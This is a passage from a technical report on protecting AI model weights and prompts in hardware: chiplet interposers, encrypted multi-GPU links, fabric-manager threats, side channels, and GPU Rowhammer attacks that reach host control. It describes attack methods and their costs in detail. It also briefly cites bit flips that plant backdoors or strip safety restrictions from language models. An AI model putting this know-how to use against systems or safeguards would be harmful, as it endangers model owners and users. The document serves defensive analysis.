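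Williams and colleagues raise two other objections to a security chiplet. An untrustworthy factory could compromise it, and it can check only the traffic that reaches it, so other dies could misbehave undetected. Nabeel and colleagues add that a chiplet responsible for checking all traffic would become a bottleneck. Rambus's chiplet avoids that bottleneck by setting the rules and leaving the other dies to enforce them on their own links, but this design relies on each die to enforce the rules on itself.

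### An active interposer that checks every transaction

Nabeel and colleagues assume that the chiplets are malicious. They put the root of trust in an active interposer and make it each chiplet's only route to the rest of the system. The interposer, not the chiplet, attaches an identity number to every request, so a chiplet can't use another's number. It also delivers each message only to the intended recipient, which prevents ordinary snooping.

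In this arrangement, only the interposer has to come from a trusted factory, so the compute dies can come from the most advanced factory available. Few trusted factories can make the most advanced chips, because such factories are so expensive to build and run. But an interposer can use an older process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, so Williams and colleagues consider it realistic to have one made in a trusted domestic factory.

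Between each chiplet and the interposer's network is a transaction monitor, which checks every request to read or write memory. Each of its rules names a chiplet or core, a range of addresses and the operations allowed there. In simplified form, a rule allows a request if:

ID = rule's ID

address AND mask = base

operation ∈ allowed operations

The AND of two binary numbers has a 1 only where both numbers do. Suppose chiplet 3 may read, but not write, the addresses that begin with 0100. The rule has a mask of 11110000 and a base of 01000000. If chiplet 3 asks to read address 01000110, ANDing the address with the mask gives 01000000, which equals the base, so the monitor allows the request. It rejects a write to the same address, or any other request that no rule allows, and returns an error to the sender. A small trusted core inside the interposer manages the rules, so software on the chiplets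 can't change them.

A second unit in the monitor checks the data being written and can block a particular value, such as an encryption key, from entering shared memory. This works only if the value appears in a form that a rule covers. A malicious chiplet could evade a rule for the original key by flipping every bit of the key before writing it.

Williams and colleagues also suggest that monitors could detect tampering inside memory dies by keeping error-correcting codes or checksums in a separate, trusted memory chiplet. Ordinary error-correcting codes and checksums use no secret key, so they catch accidental faults much better than deliberate tampering, although Williams and colleagues call these protections cryptographic.

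Transaction monitors don't understand coherence messages, so they miss GETXspy. Chacon and colleagues address this with coherence message checkers, which come in two kinds.

CMC-1 sits where each chiplet joins the interposer's network. It checks every coherence message from the chiplet to see whether the chiplet may use the address. In the forging attack, it would catch the Trojan's request for exclusive ownership, and the system would stop. Stopping protects the data, but it also lets a malicious chiplet shut down the whole system with one forbidden request.

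CMC-2 sits at the memory controllers and filters the messages sent to chiplets. When the protocol is about to broadcast an ownership request, CMC-2 checks which recipients have permission to use the address. For each chiplet without permission, it replaces the broadcast with a direct reply that hides the request, so the Trojan in GETXspy receives nothing to decode. Two chiplets with permission to use the same memory could still signal through it, but they could already exchange data there.

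A trusted interposer could have prevented Fabricked, as long as only its own core could change the routing rules. That core's software would need the same care as the firmware of AMD's Secure Processor, where one missing check allowed the attack.

### What the interposer costs

Williams and colleagues report that the coherence checkers reduce performance by about 4% on average. They simulated a 64-core RISC-V processor running programs from SPEC 2006, a collection of ordinary CPU benchmarks, on one core at a time. CMC-1 adds two steps to processing each message, and CMC-2 adds one. Programs slowed very little if they found most of their data in cache, and more if they often had to go beyond it. When several programs ran together, some combinations were faster with the checkers because CMC-2 removed unnecessary broadcasts from the network.

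The figures for power and silicon savings come from a separate design study by Park, Kim and colleagues (2020). As Williams and colleagues summarise it, a 64-core RISC-V system with a secure active interposer used 3.2% less power and 18.5% less silicon area than an unprotected system with a passive one. Silicon area fell because the network and the voltage regulators moved from the chiplets into the interposer. Placing the regulators closer to the circuits they supply also cut the largest voltage drop by 73.7%. The security features did not produce the savings in power or area.

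Logic took up only 2.68% of the interposer's area, which limits the yield lost to defects. The study appeared a year before Chacon and colleagues published the coherence checkers, so its power and area figures probably don't include the checkers. The three figures are not the result of one test on one design.

### Whether the results apply to language models

A language model's weights rarely fit in a cache, so nearly every read goes to memory. The SPEC 2006 programs that behaved this way slowed the most, which suggests that a language model could slow by more than 4%.

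On the other hand, an accelerator reads weights in long, predictable runs and can request them in advance. A delay of two or three steps per message might hardly matter, as long as the checkers can keep up with the number of messages. An H100 reading 3 TB/s in 64-byte pieces would make about 47 billion requests per second. A checker handling one request per cycle at 1 GHz would process 1 billion, so the interposer would need about 47 of them working in parallel. Checking larger pieces would reduce that number. The network itself may be a bigger difficulty, because 65-nanometre logic would have to carry traffic that now crosses plain wires between the processor and its HBM.

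No published measurement shows how fast the checkers run under a language-model workload. In an August 2026 review, Knechtel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the interposer designs, repeat the 4% figure without testing a language model. They call the security of multi-vendor chiplet systems that run such models a "critical and unaddressed security gap" because, they say, researchers have studied attacks on language models running on single-die chips but not on packages with dies from several companies.

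### Trust in factories, and what neither design can detect

Rambus's design is meant to keep a bad die out of the package, whereas the interposer allows it in but limits the memory it can reach. A manufacturer could combine the two designs, but would then need both a trusted interposer and a root of trust in every chiplet.

| | Security chiplet | Active interposer |
|---|---|---|
| What must come from a trusted source | The security chiplet, and the root of trust in every other die | The interposer's design and manufacture, and the assembly of the package |
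| Changes to the other chiplets | Each needs its own root of trust | None |
| Counterfeit die without a valid key | The security chiplet rejects it | It can run, but only within its permitted memory |
| Certified die with a hidden Trojan | It passes authentication | It can run, but only within its permitted memory |
| Secure boot | Part of the design | Left to future work |
| Support for UCIe | Compatible in principle | Left to future work |

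Split manufacturing can make it harder for a dishonest factory to design a useful Trojan. The factory that makes a chiplet never sees the wiring in the interposer, so it doesn't know the full system and may not be able to identify the best target. An active interposer can also hide some of the logic. This protection is weaker for standard parts, such as memory controllers, because the factory already knows what they do. To design a Trojan that forges coherence messages, the factory needs to know the protocol more than the wiring.

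Neither design can detect a die misusing access it legitimately has. A malicious compute die with permission to read the weights could corrupt the model's answers or hide pieces of the weights in data it is allowed to send. Nabeel and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within a chiplet, along with physical faults and leakage through power or timing.

A malicious chiplet can also infer when another is using memory by measuring delays on the shared network, without sending any forbidden requests. Williams and colleagues list this threat and conclude that their defences stop "the full spectrum of identified threats". But the monitors and checkers they describe check addresses, permissions and data, so it is hard to see how they would stop a chiplet from measuring its own delays.

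A malicious HBM die could copy or change any weights it stores in plaintext. Encrypted links would not prevent this if the memory die decrypts the data on arrival. The processor die would have to encrypt the weights before storing them and check that they are unchanged when it reads them back. This would not protect the weights from a malicious compute die, which needs the plaintext to run the model.

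## Many accelerators as one protected machine

The 397-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's B300 benchmark takes up about 397 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so its weights alone would fill five H100s. Whenever an operator splits a model across GPUs, for size or speed, data leaves one GPU's protected memory and crosses a link to another GPU.

### What crosses the links

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. Suppose a layer must compute 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, where 2 and 3 are activations and 4 and 5 are weights. GPU A holds the weight 4 and computes 8, while GPU B holds the weight 5 and computes 15. They exchange these partial sums and add them, so both end up with 23. This operation is called an all-reduce, and Asad and Grunseid note that it covers the full activations in every layer at every step.

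Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU several whole layers, and the links carry activations from one group of layers to the next. In expert parallelism, the GPUs hold different sub-networks, called experts, of a mixture-of-experts model, and the links carry each token's activations to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for it.

Weights mostly stay on their GPUs while a model serves requests. Some training methods send them over the links between GPUs, because each GPU stores only part of a layer and fetches the rest just before using it. Training also sends gradients, the corrections to the weights, over these links. An attacker with an old copy of the model might use the gradients to update it.

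If the 60 GB example model runs on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, each GPU holds 7.5 GB of weights, but every GPU receives the complete activations after each all-reduce. One compromised GPU would therefore expose an eighth of the weights but potentially every user's prompt. Someone listening to the links would also get activations, and anyone who has the model as well can use them to identify the prompt.

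### Exclusive assignment or encrypted links

NVIDIA's simplest arrangement gives a CVM one confidential GPU and no access to NVLink. Combining several GPUs this way is impractical. Yin and Wang found that, with NVLink disabled, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 10 MB/s.

For Hopper, NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. In its announcement, NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance and extended attestation to the switches. Because the CVM has exclusive use of the switches, its software configures them, and the host can't redirect the traffic to another customer's GPU.

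Exclusive assignment doesn't stop someone with a probe. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could read the links, but argues that the attacker would struggle to find equipment that decodes NVLink, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might cause errors that the user notices. Those obstacles are real, but estimates of difficulty can become outdated. TEE.fail made memory-bus attacks far cheaper than earlier estimates, although NVLink's wires carry much faster signals than a memory bus.

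Protected PCIe is also wasteful for a customer who needs only two GPUs. It supports only one arrangement, eight GPUs and four switches in one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* says this encryption puts the switches outside the trusted computing base. The host can therefore keep control of the switches and divide the GPUs among several tenants. Yin and Wang's B300 server offered 15 partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. A tenant can't have three GPUs or choose any two. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

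| | One confidential GPU | Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Blackwell partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per tenant | 1 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| NVLink traffic | None | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Who controls the switches | The tenant doesn't use them | The tenant's CVM | The host |
| Can the tenant attest the switches' configuration? | Not needed | Yes | No |

Software may restrict the choice further, because NVIDIA's container software, which the passthrough guide covers, still requires all the GPUs in a server to go to the same virtual machine. Link encryption also arrived later than the hardware. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a CVM with eight GPUs. A later post reports that eight B200s work with full encryption under driver version 590.

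### What link encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s show a noticeable loss of bandwidth, although according to the same thread Blackwell encrypts at close to the full speed of the link. Bandwidth fell by 11 to 12% when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and by 18% when the compute cores did. They report a loss of about 10% for exchanges among all four GPUs, but their measurements imply more. The all-reduce slowed from 185 to 156 GB/s (16%), and the exchange that mixture-of-experts models use slowed from 149 to 130 GB/s (13%).

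Confidential mode slows small messages the most, raising the median delay for a short write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This matters for mixture-of-experts models because they send many small messages. Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one message to several GPUs.

How much this slows a model depends on how the operator splits it. In a test with attention layers split across two GPUs, throughput fell by 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts and by 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. Another model, whose attention layers weren't split, lost 11.1% with the shorter prompts and 1.9% with the longer ones. The models and numbers of GPUs also differed, so the way of splitting may not explain the whole difference. But it makes sense that longer prompts slow a model more when its attention layers are split, because they produce more partial sums to encrypt. Both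 tests used 256-token answers. With 2,048-token answers to 32,000-token prompts, the first model showed no measurable loss even when split across eight GPUs.

### The B300 partition tests

Yin and Wang report what they believe are the first public tests of confidential partitions. Two GPUs in one CVM exchanged data at 510 GB/s over NVLink, while the driver reported that link encryption was on. By their figures, this is about 45 times faster than the path between the CVM and a GPU, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude faster. At 510 GB/s, the 60 GB example model could move between GPUs in about 0.12 seconds.

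Yin and Wang also ran two tenants at once, each with two GPUs. Each tenant saw only its own GPUs and none of the host's management interfaces. This shows that the partitions were set up correctly, but Yin and Wang don't report trying to break into one from the other.

The results for larger partitions are less certain. CVMs with four GPUs started and reported healthy links, but a software problem prevented the researchers from running a computation on them. A bug in the host's management software blocked the test with eight GPUs. The researchers also didn't compare NVLink's speed with encryption on and off, so the 510 GB/s figure can't be used to work out how much encryption slows the link.

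### What a hostile fabric manager could do

Two programs on the host control the fabric, which is the network of links and switches. The NVLink Subnet Manager sets the routing tables in the switches, while Fabric Manager sets routes on the GPU side and manages the partitions (NVIDIA, 2019, since updated for Blackwell). On B200 and B300 servers, both programs reach the switches through a network chip on the GPU board.

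A tenant can verify its CVM and each GPU, and can see whether the links appear healthy and which GPUs they connect. Yin and Wang point out that the tenant can't verify which Fabric Manager program is running, how the host configured it, or what the routing tables contain.

Suppose a model runs on GPUs A and B, and a hostile administrator changes the routes so that A's messages go to GPU C, which belongs to someone else. Suppose also that NVLink encryption works like NVIDIA's encryption over PCIe, so that only A and B have the key, and each message has an authentication tag and a counter. The administrator could then do the following:

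- Send messages to C, which would receive only ciphertext.
- Deliver an old message again, which B would reject because its counter has moved on.
- Stop delivering messages, reset a switch or deactivate the partition, any of which would stop the model. NVIDIA doesn't promise to prevent this.
- Record when the GPUs communicate and how much they send. For a mixture-of-experts model, this might reveal which sub-networks a prompt uses.

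An attacker who controls only the routing tables probably could not change a message in transit. They would need something more, such as malicious switch firmware, and the authentication tag should still expose the change.

These conclusions depend on how the GPUs get their keys. If the driver in the CVM attests each GPU and gives it a key over their encrypted session, the administrator can't substitute C for B. But if the GPUs agree on keys across the fabric without checking each other's identity, a device in the middle could agree on one key with A and another with B, then read everything A and B send each other.

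What the authentication tag covers also matters. NVLink lets one GPU write directly to another's memory, so a message needs an address as well as data. A switch has to read at least part of the address to deliver the message. If the tag doesn't cover the rest of the address, a malicious switch might move genuine data to the wrong place in the receiving GPU's memory.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's general description of GPU encryption doesn't establish how Blackwell protects NVLink. They describe AES-GCM encryption with counters on all paths into and out of the GPU, which would provide the necessary authentication tags and replay protection. But they say this of both Hopper and Blackwell, and Hopper sends NVLink traffic in plaintext in Protected PCIe mode.

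Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that tenants can attest, and signing the routing tables. OpenNebula, whose software manages private clouds, describes an existing setup that does part of this, with a separate service virtual machine controlling switches that tenants can't see. Attesting that machine would show a tenant which program set the routes. If the link encryption is sound, the tenant needs this attestation mainly to protect availability and traffic patterns, but if the encryption is flawed, protecting the weights and prompts may depend on it too.

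### Vera Rubin NVL72: a whole rack

NVIDIA says its next system protects an entire rack as one unit. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. In a technical post on the platform, NVIDIA describes a single trusted execution environment that covers all of them, with encryption on three kinds of connection:

- NVLink between GPUs;
- NVLink-C2C, which connects CPUs to GPUs and to other CPUs;
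- PCIe connections to other devices, which use IDE encryption and the TDISP protocol.

NVIDIA's previous data-centre CPU, Grace, didn't support confidential computing, but Vera does, so the model owner no longer needs to trust Intel or AMD. But NVIDIA now makes the CPUs, the GPUs and the switches, and supplies the reference values for attestation, so a serious mistake by NVIDIA could undermine every part of the rack at once.

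The encrypted connection between CPU and GPU could also remove most of the transfer delay in today's confidential mode. NVIDIA advertises 1.8 TB/s for NVLink-C2C. If encryption didn't slow it, the example model's 60 GB would cross in about 0.03 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds at the confidential rate on the B300.

A key broker that requires attestation evidence from every processor has to check all 108 and decide what to do if one fails. NVIDIA says customers can verify the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload, but it doesn't mention the NVLink switches there. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs in the earlier GB200 NVL72 rack belong to one partition by default, and an administrator can divide them into smaller ones. If Vera Rubin works the same way, its tenants will also need to know who configured the fabric.

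The hardware is reaching customers. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that production started in 2026, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) says shipments began in August. Rack-wide confidential mode may not be ready to use yet, since NVLink encryption on the B200 became available only with a later driver.

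The evidence for the rack's security comes from NVIDIA alone, as does the claim of "near-native performance". VentureBeat repeats that the system "encrypts every bus", but says its conclusions depend on whether the attestation claims hold up in production. The measurements by Yin and Wang and by Asad and Grunseid are from Blackwell systems, so they can't confirm NVIDIA's claims about Rubin. A model owner should test the rack-scale protection NVIDIA specifies before relying on it.

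### Work that spans several racks

A rack is still too small for the largest training runs. In NVIDIA's example, training a 10-trillion-parameter model in one month takes 16,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 222 racks. Traffic between racks travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, through network cards.

NVLink and NVLink-C2C encryption protect data inside the rack, and PCIe encryption ends at the network card, so something else has to encrypt data before it enters the network. Software in the CVM can do this, but it is slow for large transfers. Asad and Grunseid explain that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data moving between GPUs in different servers must pass through the CPUs of both servers.

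This is a particular problem for services that process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, because they have to send the KV cache from the first group to the second. Yin and Wang's tests used a cached prompt of 1.1 GiB. At their B300 transfer rates, that cache would take about 0.1 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.1 seconds to enter the next, not counting the time added by the network or its encryption. Neither research team measured such a service, and Yin and Wang did not study InfiniBand.

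TDISP could let a CVM accept both the GPU and the network card as trusted devices, which would allow direct transfers again. Unless the GPU encrypted the data for the GPU at the other end, the network card would handle plaintext, and its firmware would become part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA also advertises better separation between tenants through its BlueField-4 network processors. Such separation protects tenants from each other, but it doesn't by itself stop the network's operator from reading their data.

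Each machine also has to establish which other machines belong to the job. A key broker could attest every CVM and give them all the same network key, but one compromised machine would then expose the whole job's traffic. Giving each pair of racks its own key would limit the damage, but 222 racks would need 24,531 keys. During a month-long run, some machines will fail, and the broker must attest their replacements and issue new keys without letting anyone replay old messages. The SL5 Standard would have accelerators authenticate each other directly, but that alone doesn't determine who decides which accelerators may join.

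## Leakage and faults that isolation leaves open

Firewalls, encrypted links and attestation control who can read or write data directly. An attacker who can do neither may still learn about the data through a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, power, access patterns or message sizes. The attacker may also change data or a computation with a fault attack, which physically disturbs nearby hardware without sending a write request to the address it changes.

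Leakage and fault attacks can both succeed while access control works as designed, because access control only checks requests. Suppose tenant A may use rows 1 to 10 of a memory chip and tenant B may use rows 11 to 20. If A's reads slow down whenever B is busy, A learns when B is working. If A reads row 10 often enough, a bit in row 11 may flip. In both cases A requests only its own rows, so access control allows every request.

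Attackers may want a model's architecture, its users' prompts or its weights, which differ greatly in size. An architecture is a short description of the layers, their types and their dimensions. Lee and colleagues explain that many side-channel attacks on accelerators target the architecture because recovering every weight is so hard. A side channel that leaked 1,000 bits per second without errors would take about 15 years to leak the weights of the 60 GB example model, but only a quarter of a second to leak the key that encrypts them. The code that handles keys therefore needs more protection from side channels than the matrix multiplications do.

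### Timing and contention between tenants

Programs on the same GPU compete for its caches, memory and cores. A spy program with no special privileges can time its own work and infer from the delays what another program is doing. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that attackers in public clouds can arrange to run next to a victim. Wang and Oswald add that GPUs expose their performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses, more openly than CPUs do.

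Timing reveals less on an accelerator than on many simpler chips. On some microcontrollers, the time a multiplication takes depends on the numbers being multiplied. According to Lee and colleagues, accelerators can use circuits that always take the same number of cycles, so an attacker sees only coarse patterns, such as the total time for a layer. Those patterns can be enough to identify the layer. In *Leaky DNN*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the delays when a GPU switches between programs to recover a neural network's layers and their settings, but not its weights.

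NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) removes much of this competition but doesn't separate everything. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) found that MIG instances still shared a cache of address translations, which let programs in two instances signal to each other. Both programs must cooperate in a covert channel like this, so an attacker would already need a program inside the victim's instance. *NVBleed* (2025) extended covert and side channels to the links between GPUs. Encrypting those links wouldn't remove the delays the traffic causes.

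Confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one CVM, so no other tenant shares it. Gu and colleagues found that the host can still time some of the driver's transfers, but they learned only the size of a transfer from this.

Users who share a model inside a single CVM can also learn about each other's prompts. If a server reuses KV cache entries for prompts that begin the same way, a fast reply suggests that someone recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found that seven providers shared such caches between users. The attacker needs only an ordinary account but has to guess the text first, which would be much easier for a standard form with one unknown field than for an original letter. A separate cache for each user closes the channel, but the server then has to recompute prompts that several users share.

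### Memory-access patterns

An attacker who watches the memory bus can see the addresses even when memory is encrypted. Because the accelerator reads a neural network's weights layer by layer, the attacker can infer the size of each layer from the length of its run of reads.

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, showed that encryption doesn't hide a network's structure from such an attacker. They could also learn about the weights if the accelerator saved time by not writing zeros to memory. The number of writes then depended on the results of the computation, so they could feed in chosen inputs and count the writes to find relationships between the weights. Not every accelerator skips these writes, and the networks they attacked were small image networks with a tiny fraction of the example model's parameters.

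Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b have a similar weakness, because the text determines which sub-networks they read. An observer might recognise a prompt's topic from the pattern of reads. The leak shrinks when a server processes many users' tokens together, because the batch then uses most of the sub-networks.

On an H100, these reads go to HBM inside the package, where an ordinary bus probe can't reach them. To observe them, an attacker would have to open the package or already have a malicious chiplet inside it. TEE.fail exploited repeated ciphertext, which is a separate leak.

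### Power and electromagnetic emission

A circuit's power consumption depends on how many of its wires change between 0 and 1, and therefore on the numbers it processes. The changing currents also produce a weak electromagnetic field. An attacker can measure power at the supply, hold a probe near the chip or, on some machines, read power consumption through software.

The best results so far come from small devices, which an attacker can own and measure for as long as they like. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured the electromagnetic field of Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras, and recovered the model's architecture, meaning the settings of each layer, with 99.91% accuracy. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues went further and recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in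 GPU.

Applying the same method to a data-centre GPU would be much harder. Lee and colleagues point out that the attacker measures many arithmetic units at once, each working on different numbers, and may not know how the accelerator schedules them. Wang and Oswald consider GPUs more exposed than CPUs because they use more power and so emit stronger signals. Both can be true, since a strong signal is still hard to interpret if thousands of sources contribute to it. Neither experiment shows that anyone could recover the weights of a 120-billion-parameter model this way. Recovering a key from a small security processor is closer to the established uses of power analysis, and would expose the same weights.

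### The size and timing of streamed output

Chat services usually send each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of a message but normally not its length. An observer who sees encrypted messages of 1, 7 and 5 characters can't read them, but can tell that the second could be " cannot" and couldn't be "Hello".

The attacker only needs to see the network traffic, as an internet provider, someone on the same wireless network or the server's host can. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to turn sequences of token lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

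*Whisper Leak* (2025), by McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation, using the sizes and timing of messages from 28 models. In a test where about one conversation in 10,000 concerned a sensitive topic, the attack found 5 to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for many of the models. That could be enough to pick out people for further surveillance.

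Both attacks reveal information about the conversation but not about the weights. Confidential computing doesn't stop either, because the messages have to leave the protected region to reach the user.

### Data left in memory: LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs failed to isolate programs from each other. They didn't clear their local memory, a small, fast scratchpad, between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a program, or about 181 MB for one query to a 7-billion-parameter model. That was enough for an attacker to reconstruct the model's response. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU, and recovered the user's conversation, not the model.

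The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA reported that its GPUs were not affected. Apple fixed the flaw in its M3 and A17 processors, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears local memory between programs.

### Rowhammer reaches GPU memory

Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on CPU memory more than a decade ago. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip refreshes it many times a second. Repeated reads of one row make the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit flips if its cell loses too much charge before the next refresh. Modern chips detect rows that a program reads unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also read decoy rows to exceed that limit.

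In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Error correction was off. They tested four sections of memory for about 30 hours each and found only eight flips.

A single bit flip could ruin a model. The attacked models stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which five bits hold an exponent. For the weight 0.5, those bits are 01110. Changing the first 0 to 1 turns 0.5 into 32,768, which overwhelms the other weights in the layer. Such a flip cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to under 0.1%, while flips in the less significant bits had almost no effect. The attacker didn't need to choose the weight carefully, because after eight attempts at random positions the average loss of accuracy exceeded 99%.

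Lin and colleagues tested five image classifiers and no language models. A bit flip in one of gpt-oss-120b's 4-bit weights would do less damage, because these weights have a small range. However, each group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, and a flip in that scale could change all 32 by an enormous factor.

An operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong, but bit flips can also change a model in subtler ways. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a single flip planted a backdoor in a neural network and another in which at most 25 flips removed language models' safety restrictions. Both attacks require flipping particular bits, which is much harder than damaging a model at random.

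### From wrong answers to control of the host

In 2026, researchers directed fault attacks at the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A bit flip in a page table can point a program to memory that belongs to someone else. If that memory holds another page table, the program can rewrite it and grant itself access to everything on the GPU, including weights and prompts.

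Three attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went on to take control of the host. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, to be off, as it is by default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. It takes over the GPU's memory and then exploits memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver, as a GPUBreach researcher explains in The Hacker News (2026).

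Error correction stopped all these attacks until GPUThor, which reads the important rows more often than the decoy rows. The table gives the number of bit flips with error correction off.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB | Main effect | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy | Yes |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
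| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host | No |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 | Control of the host | Not tested |

GPUThor's headline figure of 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks comes from comparing its result on the A5000 with theirs on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, it caused about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and 7,155 times as many as GPUHammer, which is still enough to change what error correction can do.

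### What error correction stops

The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a different bit. The GPU then flips that fourth bit, reports success and continues with corrupted data.

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors in four sections of an A6000's memory, or about one per hour. Each error stopped every program and forced a reset. They estimate that an attacker could make a cloud server unavailable 22.7% of the time if each recovery takes 18 minutes. They also found one triple bit flip that error correction did not detect.

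Both kinds of error led to control of the host. The undetected error worked even with the IOMMU on, but the demonstration depends on that single case. After a detected error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for a program to use a corrupted page table. The attack using a detected error worked only with the IOMMU off. An attacker needs about four days to find suitable bits on a given card, then less than two minutes to carry out the attack.

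NVIDIA now recommends combining error correction with the IOMMU, monitoring for errors, reviewing how users share GPUs and choosing data-centre products where security matters most, according to OSG (2026), which runs shared computing for researchers. OSG warns that error correction does not fully mitigate the problem and that a driver update won't fix it.

### HBM and confidential mode

No published GPU Rowhammer attack has flipped bits in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor failed on an A30, both of which have HBM. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with GDDR6 and on two of the same generation as the A6000, so whether an attack works depends on the particular memory chips as well as the type of memory.

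The failures don't prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations of a row. Bits in the A6000's memory flipped after about 12,300. Error correction inside newer HBM chips may also hide single flips from the researchers. Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Neither team reports testing an H100 or a data-centre Blackwell GPU.

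Confidential mode wasn't on in any of the successful attacks, and the GPUs involved predate it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues argue that confidential mode would block their attack because one CVM has the whole GPU, so the attacker can't place data next to the victim's. They argue that MIG should block it too, because MIG gives each customer separate memory channels, but they tested neither defense.

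The argument is sound for an attacker in another virtual machine. It doesn't cover an attacker inside the CVM, such as a customer whose code the model owner agrees to run beside the model. GPUThor's attack on the host starts from this kind of unprivileged program, on a GPU with a single tenant. If a similar flaw existed in a confidential GPU, the program could read the weights in plaintext. To attack the host, it would also need to get past the firewall and encryption between the GPU and the host, which the workstation cards don't have.

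Lee and colleagues note that physical attackers can also cause faults with lasers, electromagnetic pulses, or brief disturbances of the clock or power supply, which can make a processor skip an instruction. Wang and Oswald warn that software controls for voltage and frequency sometimes let attackers cause faults without physical access. They also note that machine-learning programs tolerate random faults fairly well but not precisely aimed ones. Security firmware may be the better target, because skipping one signature check could matter more than changing any weight.

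### What the defences cost

Exclusive use of a GPU is the simplest defence against other tenants. It removes contention and keeps an attacker's data away from the victim's, and clearing the memory afterwards removes leftover data. However, part of the GPU sits idle when a model doesn't need all of it. Exclusive use also doesn't prevent leakage through power measurements or streamed output.

Constant-time code makes the duration and memory accesses of a computation independent of the secret. This is standard in cryptography, though it didn't stop the TEE.fail attack. Completely hiding which sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model uses would mean reading all of them for every token. With gpt-oss-120b, processing a request alone would then require reading about 23 times as much data. Large batches reduce both the leak and the extra data that must be read to hide it.

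Padding hides token lengths well. If a service pads every message to 32 bytes and sends 100 tokens per second, the padded text takes up only 3.2 KB per second. Hiding the timing is more noticeable, because the service must delay tokens and send them in groups or at fixed intervals. *Whisper Leak* tested random padding, grouping and dummy messages, and found that each weakened the attack but none stopped it.

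Masking protects against power and electromagnetic measurements by splitting a secret into random parts. For an activation x, a weight matrix W and a random vector r:

Wx = W(x − r) + Wr

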